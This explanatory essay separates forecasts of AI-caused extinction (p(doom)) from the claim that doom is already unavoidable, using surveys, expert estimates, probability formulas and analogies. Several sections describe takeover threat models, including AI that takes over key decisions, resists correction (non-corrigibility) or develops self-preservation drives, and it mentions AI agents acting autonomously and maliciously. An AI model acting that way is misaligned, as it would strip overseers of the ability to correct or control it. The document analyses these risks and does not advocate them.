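# High probability of AI doom and the claim that doom is already locked in

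## Two claims about AI catastrophe and who makes them

Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could cause human extinction, and a few think extinction is the most likely outcome. A listener may hear two similar-sounding claims from them, "we will probably all die" and "it is too late to stop it". The first is a forecast, while the second is about what people can still do, so someone may accept the first and reject the second.

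An illness shows the difference between the two claims. Suppose a disease kills 99 in 100 patients without treatment and 90 in 100 with it. A doctor would be right to tell a patient "you will probably die" but wrong to add that treatment is pointless, since it raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. Death can also be likely when a cure exists. If a long and painful treatment would cure most patients but nearly all of them refuse it, an insurer would be right to expect the next patient to die. "It is too late" becomes true only once the disease has passed the stage at which any treatment works.

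Both claims now have a large audience. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced his resignation in a post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the online panic that week, as millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely debate the risk of human extinction and estimate its probability.

### Superintelligence, alignment and AI doom

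Superintelligence means AI that is better than humans, singly and together, at nearly every mental task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many competing definitions, is roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, and many writers treat it as the step before superintelligence. Both terms are vague. The blogger internetofbugs, in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, objects to the comparison with humanity as a whole. Chess programs beat every human player, but humanity invented the first such program and built it by trial and error, and the blogger does not accept that these feats are equivalent. The objection has some force, because a system could satisfy the definition and still be a poor inventor if "mental task" covered only the sort of question that appears in AI tests. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing on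 whether to build such systems, does not define either term precisely, because his argument does not depend on the exact meaning. Nor does the difference between a probable disaster and an unavoidable one.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, from misuse, where people deliberately use a system to cause harm. A misaligned system can do harm even if everyone who built it meant well.

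AI doom means human extinction, or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future, caused by AI. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but humanity could recover, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. By these definitions, a disaster that killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild would not count as doom. A totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove, which Grey and Segerie list as an existential outcome, could count even if most people survived under it.

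AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the basic worry that people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, without working out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. On this argument, competitive pressure or deliberate design will make the systems capable enough to achieve their goals. AIs will then control most of what happens and steer it in ways that conflict with what is good for people. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the argument to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each step has critics, and AI Impacts lists the objection that AI may not tend to have bad goals. The worry concerns systems more capable than present ones. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement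 that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, though it adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The organisation most often associated with a very high probability of doom is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist and writer, co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Nate Soares has led it, first as executive director and later as president. In 2025 the two men published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a claim about what would happen if anyone built superintelligence, and it leaves open whether anyone will.

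MIRI began as a research group, and in 2014 and 2015 it published technical papers on how a machine might learn what to value. Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications and posts in his own name, says its main focus is now to increase the chance of an internationally enforced halt to the development of more capable general AI, and to improve the world's understanding of the situation in case somebody comes up with a better idea. He adds that MIRI still sponsors some alignment research. Soares similarly said in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) that he was much more focused on "awareness raising" than on research.

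MIRI asks governments to stop the development of advanced AI, so it presumably thinks they could. But its name often appears beside the word "doom", which can suggest that it thinks catastrophe is already unavoidable.

### Ruin and fate

"Doom" comes from an Old English word for a judgment or sentence. In modern English it can mean either ruin or a terrible fate that is already settled. A doomed ship, in the second sense, will sink whatever the crew does. In "There is a serious risk of doom," the word must mean ruin, because people don't call a certain outcome a risk. "We are doomed" can have either meaning, and many listeners will take it to mean that nothing can be done.

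It is safer to use a separate term, "locked in", for the idea of fate. An outcome is locked in when nothing humanity can still do would leave more than a negligible chance of avoiding it.

The common shorthand p(doom), for "probability of doom", refers to the probability of ruin. Axios explains it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe or doomsday, and Cappelen and colleagues define it as the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Neither definition covers whether people could have prevented the outcome, so someone who gives a p(doom) of 90% has not yet said how likely it is that ruin is locked in. Similarly, if patients refuse a treatment that works, a disease can kill 90% of them even though the treatment could have saved almost all of them.

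### What people mean by "doomer"

The word "doomer" has the same ambiguity and is also hostile. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of AI experts, mentions "doomer" and "accelerationist", a word for somebody who wants AI development to go faster, as examples of the name-calling that has made the online debate tribal. *Some reasons to not say "Doomer"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the label makes people think less clearly, because views that become part of somebody's identity are hard to discuss fruitfully.

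AISafety.info is a reference site written by specialists and volunteers who want future AI to be beneficial. Its article *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes three views that can get a person called an AI doomer.

The mildest view is that extinction from AI is plausible enough to deserve attention and some sacrifice to prevent it. Many AI researchers, engineers and policy analysts hold this view, as do heads of AI companies. AISafety.info cites the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023, whose signatories called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

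Other people think extinction is highly probable. According to AISafety.info, they generally believe that humanity will probably fail to avoid it but that it is still worth trying. The site lists Yudkowsky and others at MIRI as examples.

The remaining view is that extinction is inevitable whatever we do and not worth trying to prevent. According to AISafety.info, "doomer" often has this fatalistic meaning in other debates, such as the one about climate change, but few people are fatalistic about AI. Readers who know the word from climate debates may well assume, without noticing, that it implies fatalism about AI too.

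The label thus covers both people who want enormous efforts at prevention and people who see no point in any. This is a worse defect than vagueness about degree, since even a vague word like "tall" isn't used for short people.

It is harder to say how far to trust AISafety.info's remark that fatalism about AI is uncommon. The remark carries some weight because it comes from people who know the field from the inside, but the site supports it with no survey or count. Fatalists may also be hard for people in the field to see. Someone who believes that nothing can help has little motive to join a safety organisation, write papers or argue on forums, so most visible participants in the debate would have some hope even if fatalism were widespread outside it. The remark is therefore better evidence about those who work and write on AI risk than about the general public.

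AISafety.info also records looser uses of "doomer". People have applied it to the prediction that AI will put artists out of work, and even to the belief that AI will remain weak, which is close to the opposite of worrying about superintelligence. Outside AI, the word can mean someone who is pessimistic about technology in general. Many AI "doomers", however, are optimistic about technological progress other than AI.

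### Bensinger's labels

Bensinger responded to the confusion by proposing new names. MIRI's *July 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports the proposal and lists the lack of a consistent meaning as one drawback of "AI doomer". His first set of labels sorts people only by the probability they assign to AI catastrophe.

| Label | Stated probability of doom |
|---|---|
| AGI risk fractionalist | below 2% |
| AGI-wary | about 2–20% |
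| AGI-alarmed | about 20–80% |
| AGI-grim | above 80% |

The bands are useful at the lower end because they give different names to a person who estimates 5% and a person who estimates 90%, both of whom are "doomers" in ordinary usage. None of the names has caught on, according to AISafety.info.

At the upper end of the scale, "AGI-grim" covers everything from just over 80% to complete certainty, including the 99.99% that Axios reports for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The label therefore applies both to people who think humanity has a one-in-ten chance and should fight for it and to people who think doom is certain. Bensinger himself drew this distinction in an exchange about whether the US government would want to build AGI, writing that a "95% risk of doom isn't certainty", but that it was obviously more than enough reason not to build.

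He also proposed labels such as "AGI variabilist" and "AGI eventualist" for people's policy preferences on whether and when to build AGI. AISafety.info lists these two labels without defining them. It explains that they belong on a separate scale because the policy question is partly separate from the question of how likely extinction is, and the word "doomer" tends to merge the two.

How likely someone thinks AI doom is only partly determines whether they support building AGI, because their other beliefs and values also matter. A person who became convinced that AGI would almost certainly kill everyone would normally turn against building it. But Bostrom replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since everyone now alive is going to die anyway and superintelligence might change that. Two people who agree on the risk could still disagree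 about building it if one of them gives more weight to the lives it might extend. A commenter under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a forum discussion, adds that people who worry more about threats other than AI, or who expect AGI to take longer, may reasonably favour doing nothing about AI.

Some people in the field now group one another first by the policies they support. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* reproduces a post in which the physicist Max Tegmark describes the community splitting into two camps. He defines one camp by its wish to race to superintelligence "safely", so a person can be placed in it without stating a probability of doom.

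Neither of Bensinger's scales measures whether a policy could still succeed. A commenter under *What's in a name?*, a post about the words "optimist" and "pessimist", writes that they could pass for an "AI optimist" because they believe a treaty to prevent superintelligence is quite achievable. The commenter adds that two such optimists might agree about what superintelligence would do. Two people can both expect the worst from the technology and want it banned, while one believes a ban is within reach and the other believes no ban will ever hold.

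## What a stated probability of doom covers

Two people who agree completely about the technology can give very different values of p(doom) only because they disagree about whether a ban on superintelligence will hold. Someone who hears only the numbers will probably conclude that they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

### Degrees of belief

An insurer can put a young driver's chance of an accident this year at 5% by counting accidents in the records of thousands of other young drivers. Nobody has such records for AI doom, which has never happened. Grey and Segerie therefore describe p(doom) as a subjective probability, meaning a number for how strongly a person believes something. Someone who gives doom a 20% probability thinks it is as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn of 20 red balls and 80 white ones.

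Subjective probabilities still have to obey the rules of arithmetic, so a person who gives doom 20% must give its avoidance 80%. Forecasts can also be checked against outcomes when there are many of them. If it rains on about seven in ten of the days given a 70% chance of rain, the forecasts are good. There is no series of outcomes to check a forecast of doom against. If humanity survives, a person who said 90% may have been wrong or humanity may have been lucky, and survival alone won't show which.

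### Conditional and unconditional p(doom)

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) distinguishes p(doom) from p(doom|TAI). People typically use p(doom) to mean the unconditional probability of human extinction within this century. The conditional probability p(doom|TAI) is the probability of extinction given that transformative AI (TAI) arrives. TAI is AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and could therefore automate all human labour.

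The two kinds of probability fit together in a simple formula. Let D stand for doom and B for "somebody builds superintelligence". Then:

P(D) = P(B) × P(D|B) + P(not B) × P(D|not B)

The first product is the chance that somebody builds superintelligence and doom follows. The second is the chance that nobody builds it and AI causes doom anyway, for instance because a weaker system helps someone engineer a pandemic or helps a regime make itself permanent.

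Suppose Anna and Ben both put the probability of doom at 95% if somebody builds superintelligence and 1% if nobody does. Anna puts the chance that somebody will build it at 80%, so her p(doom) is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 76%. Ben expects a ban to hold and puts that chance at 30%, so his p(doom) is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 29%. Clara is nearly sure that somebody will build superintelligence but thinks it would probably turn out well.

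| | P(B) | P(D given B) | P(D given not B) | P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.01 | about 76% |
| Ben | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.01 | about 29% |
| Clara | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.01 | about 29% |

Ben and Clara would give the same p(doom), but Ben's view is far closer to Anna's, because he and Anna disagree only about what people will do.

If the risk of doom is 1% when nobody builds superintelligence, a person can reach an unconditional p(doom) of 95% only by thinking that somebody will almost certainly build it and that it will almost certainly be fatal if built. The first belief is a forecast about politics and business. The title of MIRI's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concerns only the second, P(D|B).

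Even P(D|B) is an average over very different cases. It covers superintelligence that a company builds next year with present methods, and superintelligence that an international project builds after fifty years of alignment research. Someone might put the probability of doom at 95% in the first case and 20% in the second, so their overall figure would depend on how likely they think each case is.

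### Estimates from individual researchers

Several researchers' estimates appeared in the press in September and October 2026, all of them for human extinction. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* gives estimates from Nate Soares of MIRI and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* includes a further remark that Hinton made to the BBC. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives an estimate from Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

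| Person | Estimate | Period | Reported condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | above 50% | next decade | none |
| Hinton | 10–20% | a few decades | none |
| Hinton, to the BBC | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | a decade | none |
| Hubinger | above 10% | next decade | none |
| Irving | about 50% | none given | none |
| Williams (second-hand) | 70% | three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown |

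The chance that something happens by a certain date can only grow as the date moves further off. Soares's ten-year figure is therefore a minimum for his figure over all time, whereas Irving's may already cover all time, so their views may differ more than the similar numbers suggest. Hinton's two figures are compatible for the same reason, though together they would put at least half of the risk in the first ten years. Retelling can also change the period. Hubinger wrote of "the next decade", but the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article has "this decade", which leaves only about four years.

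Williams gave the highest figure, but he assumed that nobody would regulate AI or coordinate a slowdown. His unconditional estimate could be much lower if he thinks either is likely. Soares says that catastrophe is not inevitable, so his estimate presumably includes some chance of the halt that he and MIRI call for.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six, and the risk from AI at about one in ten. Unlike Williams, he allowed for the chance that humanity will respond as the dangers become clearer, and he wrote that his estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. Growiec and Prettner report his one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100, but existential catastrophe is broader than extinction.

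In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, published separate probabilities for different outcomes that could be called "doom". He gave 22% to an AI takeover, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% to humanity having irreversibly damaged its future within that time. His p(doom) could therefore be accurately reported as 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on the definition. Grey and Segerie list only the 46%. His more recent warning is harder to compare with these figures. According to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

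Published lists of estimates tend to omit all these details. Growiec and Prettner give Hinton's estimate as about 50%, while Grey and Segerie give it as 10–20%. Neither list includes the question he was answering.

### What AI researchers say in surveys

AI Impacts put the same questions to a much larger group in its fourth survey of AI researchers, published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the results. In December 2024 AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in six leading venues the year before. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses. The median estimate for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very large numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents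 gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

The main question has no time limit or condition, at least in the 2023 wording that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces. A researcher may have answered 10% because they thought superintelligence fairly safe, or because they thought it deadly but unlikely ever to exist, and the median doesn't distinguish between these views.

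The organisers of the public event at Harvard adapted the question and added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". Their audience's average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The added word makes the question conditional, so a respondent who expects regulation should give a higher answer. It can't be credited with the whole gap, though, because people who attend an event on existential risk are probably more worried than most, and the surveys differed in other ways too.

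According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the survey also probably reached too few researchers at the companies that build the most capable systems, because those researchers now publish less in the venues the survey drew on. This may have lowered the figures. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found the academics more sceptical than the company researchers about AI progress becoming explosive.

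Lowering the threshold for harm changes the estimates far more than a few years' difference in the deadline or a parenthetical in the wording. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports mid-2026 forecasts of the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, who have exceptional forecasting records. For doom, Growiec and Prettner list a superforecaster estimate of 0.38%. So someone can think a major AI disaster is more likely than not and still put the chance of doom below 1%.

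### Four steps to doom

Growiec and Prettner break p(doom) down further than the formula above. They use four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have gone the way that leads towards danger:

- p₁: transformative AI arrives within the period in question.
- p₂: it takes over the most important decisions, so that people can no longer interfere. This could happen by force or because people hand the decisions over to save money and keep up with competitors.
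- p₃: its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- p₄: its goals are good at first but it is not corrigible, which means that it resists correction when circumstances change or a flaw in the goals comes to light.

In their model there are two routes to doom. Either the AI takes over with bad goals, or it takes over with good goals that later go wrong and that nobody can correct. Adding the two gives:

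p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

One of their illustrations, "Radically Agnostic", sets every step at 0.5. The first route then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the second has half that, 0.0625, for a total of about 19%. Another is named after *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It treats the arrival of transformative AI as certain but sets takeover and initial misalignment at 0.3 each, and the last step at 0.5. The routes then have probabilities of 0.09 and 0.105, for a total of about 20%.

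The totals are nearly equal, but dividing each by its p₁ gives the probability of doom once transformative AI has arrived, which is about 38% for the agnostic and still about 20% for the other. The agnostic thinks the technology is almost twice as dangerous but is unsure that it will arrive. In a third illustration, the total is 15% because a takeover is likely (0.8) but bad or uncorrectable goals are unlikely (0.1 each).

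Growiec and Prettner chose these values themselves to match totals that well-known people have stated, and they warn readers not to attribute the values to those people. As far as they know, nobody has asked experts for estimates of the separate steps.

The model has no separate step for what governments do. A successful halt would appear only as a lower p₁, as would slow technical progress if the period were short. The model also assumes that AI poses no existential risk unless it takes over. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, and that the total risk should therefore be higher than their analysis implies.

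### Where the experts differ

No survey has collected estimates of p₁ to p₄, but Severin Field's 2025 survey of AI experts provides evidence on the beliefs behind them. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were AI safety researchers. Participants rated how well they knew certain technical concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. They then read one of four short texts (three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article for comparison) and rated the statements again. Field did not ask them for a p(doom).

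The answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a tool that its users can control. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. People in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and they expected drives towards self-preservation to emerge. Even so, 77% of all participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, which are compatible.

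The groups differed on both main parts of the formula. Academics were much more inclined than safety researchers to agree that AGI is too far away to worry about (an average of 3.18 against 1.86 on a five-point scale), which bears on whether anyone will build it soon. They were also more inclined to agree that we can always turn AI off (2.93 against 1.29), which bears on what happens if someone builds it.

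Field also found that 63% of participants had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the concept better were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the alignment literature than from disagreement with it.

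The data do not establish this, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about alignment, which would produce the same correlation. Most of the safety researchers came through the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and there were so few of them that the group averages are rough. The reading exercise came closest to testing whether information changes minds. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little for Field to conclude that the texts had any effect. However, a short passage can convey only a little of a large literature.

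Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the premises behind guests' conclusions in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that disagreements about existential risk came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who are near opposite ends of the published lists, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they differ on how quickly capabilities will arrive and whether humanity could recover from failures. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of the field, but the result fits Field's and suggests that asking people for their separate forecasts would be more useful than asking for a single probability of doom.

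### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Many critics think nobody should use these numbers. There are no past cases to learn from and, as Grey and Segerie acknowledge, no standard method for estimating the probability. Hinton calls his own figure a gut feeling and told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it". The machine learning researcher Tim van Erven later regretted taking part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do.

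The surveys give critics some support. In the latest one, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines will probably do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 as the year by which it will probably be possible to automate every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a 56-year gap is hard to justify. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a similar gap in an earlier round as evidence that wording strongly affects such answers. The effect on estimates of doom seems smaller but is still considerable. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question.

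In March 2026, users of Metaculus, which scores people on the accuracy of their forecasts, put the probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three of those percentage points. But users who wrongly predict survival lose nothing, because their scores won't matter if everyone is dead.

Some researchers therefore ask experts about their worries instead. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that the team valued the answers for showing how researchers perceive risk, not for their predictive power. According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with AI Impacts' results, because a person can give doom a 10% chance and still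 worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made people underrate its methods. She replied to van Erven that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. In a more general defence, Grey and Segerie argue that nobody can look up an objective probability of doom, but governments and funders still have to set priorities, and they can reasonably consider that many people who know the technology put a substantial probability on catastrophe.

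The critics are right that a move from 15% to 20% is not a discovery, and that two researchers can't be ranked by figures that cover different periods. But this does not show that the risk is small, and people still have to judge its size. A government that lets a company train a more powerful system has in effect decided that the risk is low enough to accept, even if no official wrote down a number. Growiec and Prettner decline to predict p(doom) because it is so uncertain. They ask instead how much a planner acting for all of humanity should pay to reduce it, and find that, under realistic assumptions about people's aversion to risk, large spending on AI safety is worthwhile even if the probability of catastrophe is low.

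## What it means to say that doom is locked in

Spending on AI safety is worthwhile only if it can still make doom less likely. Growiec and Prettner assume it can, while someone who thinks doom is locked in believes that no amount of money, research or law will help. Comparing these positions requires a definition of lock-in that does not depend on how worried the speaker is.

Doom is locked in if its probability is close to 1 under every course of action still open to humanity. The claim is false if even one course of action would leave a fair chance of survival, whether or not anyone takes it. A p(doom) of 95%, by contrast, is a forecast that takes into account how people will probably respond.

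### Dead ends in medicine

Computer scientists working on intensive care have defined the same idea precisely. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) studied the records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They call a patient's condition a dead end if the patient will die whatever treatments the doctors choose from then on. In their model, each treatment moves the patient from one condition to another with some probability, until the patient recovers or dies. For any condition, one can then calculate the probability of death if the doctors make the best possible choice at every later step. The paper calls this the "minimum probability of a negative outcome", which is 1 in a dead end and lower everywhere else.

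When most patients refuse a treatment that works, the minimum risk of death is far below a good forecast. Suppose 95% refuse it and 99% of those die, while 20% of those who accept it die. A forecaster should then expect about 95% of all patients to die (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20). The minimum is only 20%, the death rate if everyone accepts. The forecast is higher because it averages over the choices patients will actually make.

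An outcome counts as locked in when the minimum is close to 1, but "close" is vague when the outcome is AI doom. Fatemi and colleagues prove that in their model, which has a finite number of conditions and treatments, there is always a gap between dead ends and everything else, so a cut-off can separate them. Nobody has proved anything similar about governments and AI companies, so two people who agree that the best plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working could still disagree about whether to call doom locked in. A one-in-ten chance is clearly not negligible, though, and with everyone's life at stake, one in a hundred probably isn't either.

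### How lock-in relates to p(doom)

Since nobody can be sure whether doom is locked in, a person can only give that claim a probability. Call this probability q, and let r be the probability of doom if it is not locked in. Doom can then come about in two ways. Either it is locked in, in which case it follows almost certainly, or people could have avoided it and it happens anyway. Treating "almost certainly" as a probability of 1 and adding the two gives:

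P(D) = q + (1 − q)r

The second term cannot be negative, so q cannot exceed P(D). Someone who puts p(doom) at 20% contradicts themselves if they also think there is a 30% chance that doom is already locked in. But q can be zero even when p(doom) is high. Suppose Dora is sure that humanity could still avoid doom (q = 0) but thinks it very probably won't (r = 0.95). Her p(doom) is 95%. Emil thinks it is probably too late (q = 0.9) and that humanity has an even chance of avoiding doom if it isn't (r = 0.5). His p(doom) is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, which is also 95%.

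Dora should expect much more than Emil from a campaign to prevent doom. If the campaign halved r, Dora's p(doom) would fall from 95% to 47.5%, while Emil's would fall only to 92.5%. Emil thinks there is a 90% chance that no campaign could work, so by his estimate even a perfect one could not raise the chance of survival above 10%.

A low p(doom) can also be entirely locked in. Farah thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody has already made a fatal mistake that nobody can undo, and that humanity is otherwise completely safe (q = 0.1, r = 0). She is far more optimistic than Dora, yet she sees no use in trying to reduce the risk.

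Someone certain of doom could still consistently set q at 0. The formula is equivalent to 1 − P(D) = (1 − q)(1 − r), so doom is certain if either q or r is 1. Setting q at 0 and r at 1 means believing that people have a real chance to avoid doom but will certainly waste it. A probability of doom conditional on building superintelligence also leaves q open, because it doesn't cover whether humanity can avoid building it.

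### A bus, an asteroid and an envelope

A bus is heading for a cliff. Its brakes work, but the driver insists that the road continues, and the passengers are 95% sure he will drive over the edge. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines an "inevitable collision state" as one from which every path the vehicle can physically follow ends in a collision. The bus is not in such a state because the driver can still brake, so the crash is very likely but not locked in.

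Suppose that an asteroid has a 10% chance of hitting the Earth and nobody can deflect it. The 10% reflects astronomers' uncertainty about the orbit. If the asteroid is on a collision course, the impact is already unavoidable, and if it isn't, there is no danger, so q = 0.1 and r = 0. The impact may therefore be locked in even though its probability is only 10% whatever people do.

The asteroid example shows that "probability" needs two meanings here. In the definition of lock-in, it means the chance of doom given how the world actually is, including facts that nobody has measured. But q is a person's degree of belief that the world is in a state where doom is locked in.

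For the last case, imagine that somebody has drawn one of 20 slips of paper, 19 of them marked "doom", and sealed it in an envelope. Whatever is on the slip will happen. Anyone who knows about the draw should put the probability of doom at 95%, as the passengers on the bus did, but here the whole 95% is the probability that doom is already locked in. Opening the envelope would raise that figure to 100% or reduce it to zero, but the draw has already settled whether doom is locked in. So an outcome can be locked in before anyone knows it, and people can also believe that an outcome is locked in when it isn't.

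| Case | P(D) | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus with working brakes | 95% | 0 | 0.95 |
| Asteroid | 10% | 0.1 | 0 |
| Sealed envelope | 95% | 0.95 | 0 |

The fact in the envelope can be settled while the outcome is still open. If the envelope contained a patient's test result for a curable infection, doctors could still treat the infection and prevent the patient's death. Similarly, whether today's alignment methods would work on a superintelligence may already have a definite answer that nobody knows. Even if the answer is no, doom would follow only if somebody built a superintelligence with those methods.

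The asteroid example also shows that "nothing we do changes the odds" doesn't imply "doom is fixed". No one can change the odds of an impact, but the asteroid is 90% likely to miss. Similarly, if the probability of AI doom is about 10% whatever people do, their choices make no difference to the odds, but doom isn't locked in. Someone who thinks that superintelligence is certain to arrive, and that its character depends on facts no one can influence, may say "it's out of our hands" and still expect a good outcome. The implication does hold in the other direction. If doom is locked in, its probability is near 100% whatever people do, so their choices can hardly change it.

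### Whose actions count

A passenger at the back of a bus can't reach the brake, so she can truthfully say there is nothing she can do, but not that nothing can stop the bus. "We" is even more ambiguous than "I", because it can refer to a campaign group, a company, a country or all of humanity.

Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* reports an interview with Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell says that if the head of one company refused to release another system before solving the problem of control, the investors would fire him and the company would go out of business, to no benefit. But he also says that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said they want to stop if everyone else does. On this account, the leading companies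 could stop together, even though one company could achieve almost nothing by stopping alone. Russell takes remarks like Amodei's and Hassabis's as a signal that governments should arrange an agreement or impose one.

The definition of lock-in above refers to the courses of action open to humanity, which include everything that all governments, companies and citizens could do together. Lock-in is therefore a very strong claim, and it isn't established by showing that a campaign group has no influence or that a single country would only lose its place in a race by acting alone.

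*Feasibility* (2016), a political theory paper, offers a way to make sense of joint action without treating humanity as an agent, which it arguably isn't, since it has no single will and never decides anything. The paper treats a group as all the individuals whose separate acts make up the joint act. An action is feasible for the group to the extent that the group is likely to succeed if it tries, so a bare possibility of success is not enough. The paper also argues that some joint actions that seem feasible are not, so the test needs care. By this test, a halt is feasible to the extent that governments would be likely to manage to enforce one if they all tried. That depends partly on a technical matter, whether inspectors could find hidden computing centres. Getting all the governments to try is a further difficulty.

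### Will not and cannot

"Governments will never agree to stop" is a forecast about what people will choose, while "Governments cannot stop" is about what would happen if they tried. The philosopher David Estlund draws this distinction in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011). He proposes that a person can do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. He imagines a man, Joe, who cares so little about his neighbour that he will certainly never try to help her. Joe can still help her, because he would tend to succeed if he tried. But nobody has the ability to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack, though anyone might do it by chance.

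On Estlund's view, being certain that people won't do something doesn't show that they can't. If governments would succeed in enforcing a halt if they tried and persisted, then they are able to enforce one, however unlikely they are to try. If a superintelligence happened to be kind, that would be more like drawing the jack of hearts than like something its makers had the ability to bring about. But a fair chance of survival means that doom isn't locked in, even if that chance depends on luck.

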